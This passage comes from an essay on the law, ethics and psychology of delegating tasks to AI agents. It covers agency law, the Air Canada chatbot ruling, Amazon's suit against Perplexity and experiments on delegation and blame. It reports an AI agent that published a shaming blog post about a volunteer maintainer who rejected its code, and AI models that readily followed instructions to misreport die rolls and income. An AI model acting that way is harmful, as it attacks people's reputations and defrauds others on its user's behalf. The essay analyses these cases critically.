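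The gym booking was short, cheap and routine, so anyone sorting tasks in advance would probably have approved it. The harm came from one step in the middle, and a rule about irreversible actions would have prevented it only if the agent had recognised that step as irreversible. A permission limited to Andrew's own bookings would not have depended on the agent's judgement, but only the gym's software could have enforced it.

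Chains of agents create a further problem. Suppose her agent asks a booking service's agent, which asks the restaurant's. The detail about the guest who does not eat fish may get lost on the way, and she can't inspect agents she has never dealt with. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the one it hired and sign a report on it, so that she has to trust only her own agent's ability to check. At certain points, which they call liability firebreaks, an agent would have to accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask her for fresh authority. The companies behind the agents would have to agree to this, and a company that sells cheap, fast bookings has an obvious reason to avoid both options. Tomašev and colleagues expect this commercial pressure and want regulators to make some checks compulsory, for instance on payments and health data.

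## Responsibility and authority in law and ethics

Courts already have to decide who is responsible for what an AI agent does, whether or not the companies behind these agents ever accept liability firebreaks. Suppose the woman's agent books a table for sixteen on Friday instead of six, and the restaurant charges £10 for every guest who doesn't turn up. Somebody owes the restaurant £100 for the ten missing guests, but the woman asked for six, the company that built the agent has never heard of the restaurant, and the program that made the mistake has no money.

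### What lawyers mean by an agent

If a human assistant had made the booking, a lawyer would apply agency law, the rules on when one person's acts count as another's. The standard American summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another person, the agent, will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so. The principal need not watch every step, but she must be able to give the agent new instructions along the way.

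The agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty, which means putting her interests before his own when he acts for her. If he books her a dinner and the restaurant secretly pays him a commission, he has to hand it over to her, even if the dinner was excellent.

An agent's acts can bind the person he acts for, the principal, in two ways. Actual authority covers whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what she has told him. Apparent authority covers whatever an outsider reasonably believes the principal has authorised, because of something she said or did. For example, a principal might let her agent book large parties at the same restaurant for years, then tell him privately never to book for more than six. If he then books for sixteen, he has no actual authority, but the restaurant can hold her to the booking because it knew only about the earlier ones. If the booking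 costs her £100, she can claim that from him.

The law also treats her as knowing anything he learns on the job that matters to the job, which lawyers call imputed knowledge. If the restaurant told him about the charge for missing guests, she can't argue that nobody told her.

### An instrument of its user

Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the *Restatement*, argues in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) that software can't enter into this relationship. Mik's review, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), quotes DeMott's description of an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and the legal agent of neither. Software is not a person, so it can't consent to anything, owe anyone loyalty or repay the £100. Mik adds that legal personhood comes from a legislature's decision, however much computing power a system has.

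On this view, the woman is in the same legal position as someone whose finger slipped on the booking form, even though the agent worked without supervision. The reasons for charging her don't depend on who chose the number. She decided to use the agent, she benefits from it, and the restaurant couldn't see what she had told the agent. The result may still seem harsh, since a slip of the finger would have been her own mistake and this one wasn't.

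DeMott thinks lawyers could borrow parts of agency law, such as apparent authority, when someone presents a tool to outsiders as if it could act on that person's behalf. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot promises a customer a private room that the owners had told it never to offer. The customer can't see those instructions, and apparent authority would protect her because the owners put the chatbot there to deal with customers.

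Mik partly disagrees. She argues that if the chatbot is only a tool, its owners are liable for using it and the doctrine is unnecessary. She also doubts that the doctrine fits, because it requires customers to believe they are dealing with both an agent and the principal behind it. Someone who uses a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably thinks they are just dealing with Amazon. This is convincing for a company's own website, but less so for an AI agent that emails a restaurant saying it is writing for a named customer. The restaurant knows it is dealing with an intermediary, and may reasonably wonder what the customer authorised.

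Imputed knowledge would cause trouble if courts applied it to software. DeMott notes that it could simplify lawsuits, because an outsider would not have to prove what the user actually knew. But the law could then treat the user as knowing everything relevant that her agent had come across. Mik urges caution because the doctrine was meant for knowledge in human brains, and what a model has learned is hard to extract. Her point applies mainly to what the model learned in training. The pages an agent reads during a task are often logged, so a court could check whether any of them mentioned the £10 charge.

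### Agency law as a model

Other writers use agency law to identify what could go wrong with AI agents, without claiming that they meet the legal definition of an agent. Kolt (2026) combines agency law with the economics of the principal-agent problem and argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret and operates at great speed and scale.

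Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, note that computer scientists and lawyers both face the problem of incomplete instructions, and that both have ways to keep an agent acting as its principal wants. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software engineering can constrain an AI agent, arguably more strongly than the law constrains a human one. They mean arrangements in which a program must request whatever it needs from another company's server. The server can reject the request, whereas the law penalises a disloyal human agent afterwards. This works only if somebody has built the server properly, which the gym's supplier in the previous section had not done.

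DeMott warns that borrowing selectively from agency law could detach its terms from the rules that give them meaning. Her own approach, which treats the AI agent as the user's instrument, establishes whom the restaurant can charge but doesn't protect the user from the company that supplied the agent. An instrument owes its user no loyalty, and its supplier doesn't owe the user an agent's loyalty just because it made the instrument. If the AI agent favours restaurants that pay the supplier commission, the user would have to rely on their contract or on consumer law.

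*AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) addresses this problem, defining shadow principals as parties other than the user who can influence what the user's agent does. Lee concludes that existing agency law can't deal with them adequately, but would rework it rather than abandon it. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also favours agency law, as a way to attribute AI systems' actions to people without granting the systems personhood. DeMott would probably accept that aim, since she too wants a person to be answerable, but she would pursue it without calling the software an agent.

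### Contracts that nobody has read

In 1999, the Uniform Law Commission published the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute that nearly every American state has since adopted. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A person can also form a contract with a program by freely doing something that she knows, or has reason to know, will make the program complete the deal. In most of the United States, then, the woman's agent and the restaurant's booking system could make a binding contract without anyone reviewing it.

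An electronic agent in this sense is any program, however simple, that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. In their official comment, the drafters call it a tool and reason that a tool's user is generally responsible for the results because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". They also foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition.

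Section 14 establishes that a contract can exist, but not who bears the cost of a mistake in it. Section 10 of the act helps people who make a mistake when dealing with someone else's program. If the woman herself typed 16 into a form that gave her no chance to correct it, she could cancel, provided she told the restaurant promptly and had not benefited. But the section covers an individual's own error, so it doesn't obviously help when her agent enters the 16. She would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which might release her if the restaurant ought to have noticed the error, as a restaurant with twelve seats probably should have.

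Similar problems arise with payments. In KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*, several large banks warn that customers can dispute charges they didn't authorise, but may have to pay if they authorised an AI system to buy things and it misunderstood them. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox* reports that Best Buy's terms make customers responsible for what their agents do, while American Express now covers some charges that result from an agent's error. The article also cites a Visa study of 22 AI models, in which shopping agents failed in about 43% of test runs. In more than half of those failures, and so in over a fifth of all runs, the agent bought something that did not match the customer's requirements. Agents may fail less often for real shoppers, but disputes over who pays will probably still arise.

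### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement rate within 90 days. He did so, but Air Canada refused his application. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel.

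Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In its February 2024 decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, it held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

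Mik cites the case to support her view that customers see one party rather than two. It is a small claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But Air Canada's argument seems no stronger for a chatbot that can also issue tickets, since the airline would be denying responsibility for the system it had put in charge of selling them.

### A user's permission and a shop's refusal

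A harder case than Moffatt's arises when a customer sends her own AI agent to a business that does not want to deal with it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the Comet browser, whose AI assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release not to let its AI products use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label to Comet's requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block them.

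Both companies had commercial reasons for their positions. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity as saying that Amazon disliked agents because they "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising". Amazon said that Comet was covertly entering customers' private accounts and putting their security at risk.

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 a district judge, Maxine Chesney, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet off Amazon until the case ended. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she found a user's permission did not override Amazon's refusal. Eight days later, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping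 Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had put the order on hold.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction, concluding that it was the user who was accessing Amazon, by means of Comet. According to the court's account, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on how to move around the site. The court inferred that the assistant could not act wholly independently, and wrote that, however advanced, it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

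According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals for using an agent. They applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. They stressed that their decision was narrow. Perplexity might still be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, and Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

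The ruling helped Perplexity by treating the access as the user's act, but the law professor Eric Goldman, in a comment on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon might then have claims against its own customers. He also thinks a supplier that helps its users enough might legally count as the one acting, though nobody yet knows how much help that would take. Perplexity benefited because its assistant was the user's tool, while Air Canada had to pay because its chatbot was part of the airline's website. Software that counts as a tool isn't itself liable, but a court still has to decide whether it is the user's tool or the company's.

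In September the Ninth Circuit rejected another Amazon request to keep Comet out. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* quotes the August opinion's view that an injunction would "impair consumer choice". Amazon then relied on contract law rather than hacking law. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, with a message that unauthorised agents breach conditions its customers have accepted.

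Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended suit. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge dismissed parts of the suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling relied on evidence that the user's own computer connected to Amazon. If some version of the assistant connected from Perplexity's servers instead, it would be harder to say that only the user had gained access.

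Neither Amazon nor Perplexity has won yet, but Amazon has a fair point about the limits of a user's permission. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A shop may also refuse to deal with a customer's human assistant, even if the customer consents, because she can pass on only the permissions she has. Perplexity's best reply is that the customer does have permission to shop at Amazon and can choose her own browser. The companies' main disagreement is over whether an AI agent is more like a browser or a human assistant.

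### The attack on a volunteer

These disputes at least involved a company to sue, but Scott Shambaugh had none when an AI agent attacked him in early 2026. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* reports that Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the free code library Matplotlib, rejected code that the agent, which ran on OpenClaw, had submitted. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post on its own blog that portrayed his routine decision as prejudice and tried to shame him into accepting the code. The person who ran the agent later contacted him anonymously and said that it had acted on its own, with little oversight.

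If that is true, nobody decided to attack Shambaugh. The operator presumably wanted the agent to contribute code, much as Andrew wanted his gym class, and the agent chose a method no one had asked for. It is unclear whether this excuses the operator.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would produce harms for which nobody could fairly be responsible. His argument has roughly this form:

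1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour and control it well enough.
2. With machines that learn, neither the makers nor the users can do this.
3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. So for some of the harm these machines cause, nobody is responsible.

Matthias was thinking of machines that keep learning while in use. The models behind today's agents mostly don't change during a task, but their makers still can't fully predict what they will do, so the second premise holds.

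The first premise is the weak one. The owner of a bad-tempered dog can't predict whom it will bite, but we blame him if he lets it loose in a playground, because he knew it might bite someone. Similarly, someone who gives an agent a blog and lets it deal with strangers unsupervised risks harming other people's reputations. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), challenges those who believe in the gap to say exactly when it occurs, given that people can be responsible for the risks they take. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including demanding an explanation and asking them to put things right. The operator might deserve little blame for the post's wording but still owe Shambaugh an explanation, an apology and the removal of the post.

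These replies don't cover every case. If someone takes sensible precautions and the agent still does harm that nobody had reason to expect, it would be unfair to blame her. Königs asks why that would be worse than an ordinary accident, which also leaves nobody to blame. It may be no worse where compensation is concerned, since the law can make someone pay without finding fault, as it often does when dangerous animals cause harm. The comparison is less comforting for Shambaugh, because the agent published a case against him and he had good reason to want a human being to withdraw it.

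Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law must establish which AI system did the harm before it can hold anyone accountable, which is difficult when agents can copy themselves, split and merge. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan writes that for two thousand years non-human legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned and replaced. Some AI agents act without any identifiable officeholder. In the Matplotlib case a person was responsible but was at first difficult to identify.

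### Blaming the nearest person

The bioethicist who wrote the Truthdig article proposes that every agent should have a "human-of-record", a named person who authorises what the agent may do and answers for its actions even when it exceeds that authority. This would prevent what he calls responsibility laundering, in which people blame the software for what they set in motion. A human-of-record would have given Shambaugh someone to complain to straight away.

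But a named person can also become a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The blame falls on a human operator who had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it rather than the person.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots misunderstood what was happening and held the nose up until the plane stalled. They made serious mistakes, but "pilot error" is only part of the explanation, because automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that height, and they had to take over just when the speed sensors had failed.

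People who may be blamed for an AI agent's actions differ in how much control they have over its supervision. The operator in the Matplotlib case apparently chose to give the agent little oversight, and could have restricted it or read its posts before they appeared. An employee whose firm makes her approve 300 agent actions in an eight-hour day has much less choice. She has at most 96 seconds for each on average, and the firm can point to her approval when one goes wrong.

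Firms that use AI can also be held responsible for mistakes they can do little to prevent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, although the provider trained the model and customers can control little beyond its instructions and permissions. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026 could instead make both the companies that build agents and the businesses that run them liable, in civil and criminal law, when the agents hack something.

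Two safeguards in the bioethicist's scheme would help the employee more than a public record of her name. The agent would have a narrow, written limit on what it may do and to whom, and she could stop it at any time without her employer penalising her. Together, these would give her some of the control that makes it fair to hold her responsible. She would have very little control if her employer expected her to get through all 300 approvals regardless.

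## Effects on the person who delegates

Economists and psychologists have run experiments on whether people behave as well through an agent as they do in person, and whether they still feel that the result is their own doing. Most of these experiments involve small sums of money, and the delegates are usually other people or very simple programs, so the results apply only loosely to someone who has an AI agent book dinner.

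### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report die rolls, a common way of measuring dishonesty. Participants saw each roll on a screen and earned as many US cents as the number they reported, even if the report was false. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a 6 earned 60.

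The first study divided 597 people in the United States into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which each group instructed in a different way.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll herself | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated which number the program should report for each face of the die | About 75% |
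| Training examples | Chose one of three sets of examples, in which the reports were accurate, sometimes too high, or always 6 | About 50% |
| Broad goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let those in the delegation groups report the rolls themselves instead. About half delegated, whichever method they had, and the proportions who were honest were almost the same as in the first study.

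The researchers attribute the pattern to the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. A participant who uses explicit rules has to specify that a 1 should become a 6, which is hard to distinguish from telling the lie herself. If she turns a dial towards profit instead, she never states a false number and leaves the dishonest means to the program. She may still know what will happen, since people in a separate test mostly predicted correctly what a program trained on each set of examples would do.

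This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, and found no clear pattern. They had not expected explicit rules to reduce honesty, because a rule leaves no room for pretending. Perhaps writing one dishonest rule is easier than telling a series of lies.

It would be wrong to conclude from the 15% figure that the other 85% of people set out to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have had a one in seven chance, about 14%, of being classed as honest. A participant who moved it a single notch from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. The design of the dial can't explain everything, though, because the main results held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

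People usually instruct AI agents in ordinary sentences, which can be as exact as a rule or as vague as a dial setting. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot. They reported that they had intended about 25% of the instructions to ask for some cheating, about the same as with explicit rules. Independent raters put the figure at 40%. There was no evidence that people asked the chatbot to cheat more than they asked the human.

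The larger difference was in the delegates' behaviour. When told to cheat as much as possible, three of the four AI models tested complied 98% of the time, and the fourth, Llama 3.3, complied 79% of the time. Another 975 people acted as human agents and could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what their principals wanted, so refusing could cost them money. Across this study and a later one about tax, human agents complied with only about 25 to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible.

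The tax study tested a more serious form of cheating. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models were more cautious here but still complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing. On average, people intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. The difference is small for one person but could matter to a tax authority if millions of people delegated their returns.

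Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty is wrong had little effect on most of the models. The most effective warning was an outright ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to include it.

The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may comply at different rates. The effect on the principal depends less on the model. A human assistant who says "I'd rather not write that" gives his employer a chance to think again, and she loses that chance with any delegate that complies immediately. How she instructs the delegate also matters. Telling an AI agent to "keep my tax bill as low as possible" is similar to setting the dial.

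*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation improved people's behaviour in a game where group members risk losing money unless they contribute enough between them. One possible reason is that people who decide on a policy in advance are less tempted to contribute less when they see others doing so. In the die-roll task, by contrast, planning ahead only made cheating more comfortable.

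### Who gets the blame

Someone who delegates a dishonest or unfair choice may also hope that others will blame the delegate. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how well this works among students in Zurich.

Each group had four members and 20 points to share, each worth three Swiss francs. Player A could divide the points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for C and D. A could also pass the decision to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one player, either C or D, could pay a point to take up to seven points from the others. In a variant of the game, A could pass the decision to a computerised die instead, which chose the unfair split 40% of the time.

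| Who made the unfair choice | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die, after A delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

When B made the unfair choice, A lost an average of 1.31 points, compared with 4.27 when A made it directly, even though A could have guaranteed a fair split instead of delegating. Delegating also earned A the most points on average. A kept 9 − 4.27 = 4.73 points after choosing the unfair split and 4.80 after choosing the fair one. Of the Bs who received the decision, 40% chose the unfair split, so delegating earned A 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points.

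Participants seem to have understood this. When nobody could punish anyone, 17% of 35 As delegated, compared with 56% of 36 when punishment was possible. The groups were small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. In another version, 96 people played ten rounds with changing partners, and the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. The players who lost out never learned to punish A more.

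Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people assign blame according to how much each player's action raised the chance of the unfair result. A separate group guessed, on average, that 34% of Bs would choose unfairly. By their guesses, the chance of an unfair split was about 33% before anyone acted, 34% once A delegated, and 100% once B chose it. On this measure, A bears about 2% of the responsibility and B about 98%.

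Delegating can reduce punishment even when the delegate is certain to do the bad thing, though by the same reasoning it should then offer very little protection. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl and Grossman (2013) gave the intermediary only unfair options. Players punished delegators less than people who chose selfishly in person, and they punished the powerless intermediary more. They did not do this when the intermediary could only set off a random draw. So a delegate seems to attract blame by appearing to choose, even if the choice makes no difference to how fair the result is.

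An AI agent appears to choose, as B does, but like the die, it has no points to lose. Companies have already tried blaming software. After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's fares rose sharply, and the airline said its automated booking system had responded to demand. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether people can avoid punishment by delegating a task to a machine. At a German university, 149 participants each solved ten picture puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. For some the delegate was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Participants also said how much they would add to or take from the pay of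 the person responsible for their own bonus, up to €4 either way, depending on whether that person had delegated and whether the answer was right.

People who delegated received no less credit for a right answer than people who used their own. In the machine group, the average reward was €2.70 for those who delegated and €2.38 for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After a wrong answer, people who had delegated fared significantly better if a machine had made the mistake than if a person had.

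The two experiments measured different things, so this result need not contradict the one with the die, where A escaped less blame by delegating to a device than to a person. In the die experiment, the unfair split was greedy, and people could punish B for choosing it. Here, the wrong answer was an honest mistake, and people could change only the delegator's pay, whoever had made the mistake. Together the results suggest that delegating to a machine excuses a mistake better than it excuses selfishness. People may therefore sympathise with a user whose AI agent books the wrong night, but may not if it deletes a stranger's gym booking for her benefit.

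Participants in the German study delegated to machines about as often as to people, which suggests they did not anticipate the advantage. However, they played only once, and the Zurich students delegated more as they gained experience.

Two later studies reached different results on whether people react to AI as they do to a person. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025) found that people punished selfish decisions about equally whether the advice came from an AI system or a person, and put some of the blame on the AI system. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were less fair, trusting and cooperative when a language model made their partner's decision. But they were about as generous when the partner had chosen to delegate as when the model had been assigned at random.

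### What people pay to decide for themselves

People refuse to delegate surprisingly often, given that it can save effort and deflect blame. The calculation in the earlier section on acting through others assumed that a principal cares only about how good the restaurant is. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013; published in *Econometrica* in 2014) measured what people will give up just to make the decision themselves.

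A principal and an agent each wanted a project to succeed but preferred different versions of it. Whoever had the right to decide chose the version and how much to spend on effort. The effort set the probability of success. The principal named the least effort she would accept from the agent, so she didn't have to guess how hard he would work. The right passed to him only if he chose at least that much.

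At exactly the effort she named, she should be indifferent between keeping the right and giving it up. Each option is then a lottery, with a certain chance of a certain payoff. Later, the researchers showed her both lotteries without mentioning the project or the agent, and asked what sum of money each was worth to her. If she valued the right to decide for its own sake, the sums should satisfy

value of the lottery if she decides + value of deciding = value of the lottery if he decides.

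Suppose she says the first lottery is worth £6 and the second £7. Since she was indifferent between them during the game, deciding for herself must have been worth £1 to her. On average, the real participants showed a similar difference, valuing the lotteries they got by delegating 16.7% more than those they got by keeping control. The researchers found the effect in all ten versions of the game. It grew with the amount of money at stake, so people were not just adding a small fixed sum for the fun of choosing.

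A preference of this size would change the woman's decision in the earlier calculation. When the human assistant worked harder because of being trusted, giving up the right to decide was worth 75 to her and keeping it was worth 74.8. If she wanted 16.7% more in return for giving up control, she would delegate only if doing so was worth at least 87.3.

People valued the right to decide more when the agent's interests were closer to their own, so they were not simply protecting themselves from a bad choice. In experiments in France and Japan, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, examined whether the motive was a desire for power, for independence from other people, or for self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country.

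A wish to rely on oneself could lead someone to refuse an AI agent as easily as a human assistant, whereas a wish for power over other people would not explain refusing the AI agent, because refusing to use a program gives nobody power over a person. If people want to rely on themselves, a right to overrule an agent would also be worth less to someone who never exercises that right, because she still relies on the agent.

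In both the later die-roll study and the tax study by Köbis and colleagues, participants tried doing the job themselves, giving it to a person and giving it to a machine. Afterwards, 74% in each study said they would rather do it themselves next time. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who cheated shared it. Part of the reason may be that writing instructions for reporting ten die rolls is hardly less work than reporting them.

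This method can't measure how much people value doing their own arithmetic, because a calculator has no preferences and doesn't choose between options. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler, cited by Bartling and colleagues, in which people relied too much on their own quiz answers even though a partner's answers could have earned them more. People may therefore prefer to find their own answers as well as make their own choices. But most people seem happy to leave long division to a calculator. Storing information in a notebook offers nothing comparable to measure, because it takes no decisions away from the owner.

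The marketing professor Stefano Puntoni and his colleagues argued in *Consumers and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that handing a task to AI can make people feel empowered, when it helps them achieve their goals, or replaced, when it reduces their sense of autonomy or control. If an agent chooses and books a restaurant for a group of friends, a woman who dreads phoning restaurants may be delighted, while a friend who is known for finding good places may feel that the agent has taken over the part he enjoyed.

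This distinction describes how people feel but doesn't predict which feeling they will have. In related research, Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni (2018) offer a partial prediction: people resist automation in activities they identify with, because they can no longer credit the result to their own skill. Puntoni also told The Indian Express that people might come to see AI agents as extensions of themselves, and so feel in control of even very autonomous ones, but he called this "very speculative".

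### The feeling of having done it

Psychologists call the feeling of causing an outcome the "sense of agency". A person normally has it when she flicks a switch and the light comes on, but not when someone else flicks it. Asking people about it directly is unreliable because they may report what they think must have happened rather than what they felt, so many researchers have used an indirect measure called intentional binding.

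The standard demonstration comes from *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002). Participants pressed a key whenever they liked and heard a tone a quarter of a second later. They watched a fast-moving clock hand and reported where it had been when they pressed the key or heard the tone. They placed the key press about 15 milliseconds too late and the tone about 46 milliseconds too early, so the two seemed closer together than they were. When the researchers used a magnetic pulse to the brain to make the finger twitch, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart. This suggests that people perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time when they meant to act.

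In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian and colleagues (2012) used this measure in a flight simulator. Participants supervised an aircraft that sometimes had to avoid another, with the autopilot set to do more or less of the work. They estimated the time between an action and the signal that followed it. The more the autopilot did, the longer the interval seemed, and the less control participants said they had felt.

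This measure may be weak evidence. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki, Lush and colleagues, 2019), people kept their own hands still while they watched a virtual hand press a button. The press and the tone seemed as close together as when they pressed the button themselves. The effect may therefore show that people see one event as causing another, whether or not they feel responsible for it. Berberian and colleagues' result does not rest on timing alone, since their participants also gave direct ratings. But those ratings could simply be accurate. If an autopilot chooses the manoeuvre, the person watching does have less control, and failing to notice that would be more worrying.

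The measure also works only over very short delays. An AI agent may take minutes to book a table, and over that time an error of a few milliseconds in judging when the confirmation arrived would not be meaningful. To find out whether the woman feels that she booked the dinner, researchers would have to ask her.

### Accepting wrong answers

Feeling in control is not much use to a person who doesn't notice mistakes. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave tested whether people using a chatbot notice mistakes. Their puzzles had a tempting wrong answer, like the one in which a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

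In three experiments by Shaw and Nave, 1,372 people worked on puzzles and could consult an AI assistant, which they did on more than half the puzzles. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their scores, but the assistant's wrong answers still misled them.

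"Surrender" may be too harsh a word for some of this behaviour. Someone who has always found a chatbot right about simple puzzles has good reason to trust it, just as the busy principal had good reason not to check a well-informed assistant. These participants could not know that the researchers had arranged the errors. Their confidence is harder to defend, because it rose when they used the assistant, even if its answer was wrong.

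People treat much older tools in a similar way. For *When calculators lie* (2019), LaCour, Cantú and Davis programmed an on-screen calculator to give some answers that were 15% too high. Very few users showed suspicion, though those better with numbers were more likely to. Risko and colleagues (2019) likewise found that people rarely noticed when someone had secretly added a word to a list they had saved on a computer.

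So people accept wrong results with or without AI, but some errors are easier to catch than others. A careful person can check a calculator's answer by rounding the numbers and seeing whether it is about the right size. In the puzzle, she can add £1.10 and 10p and find that the total is too high. If an AI agent tells her that a restaurant is the best quiet place available on Friday, she has no such quick test and would have to repeat much of the search to find out whether the agent was wrong.

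## Letting a machine decide what one wants

Shaw and Nave could tell when people had accepted a wrong answer because their puzzle has one correct answer, which is that the ball costs 5p. Nobody can check an answer to "what should I do on Friday?" in the same way. If a woman asks a chatbot this question and agrees to its suggestion of dinner with friends, she may have discovered what she wanted, or she may want it only because the chatbot suggested it. In the second case, the chatbot has influenced her goal as well as how she pursues it. Whether she could delegate wanting itself depends on what wanting involves.

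### Two levels of wanting

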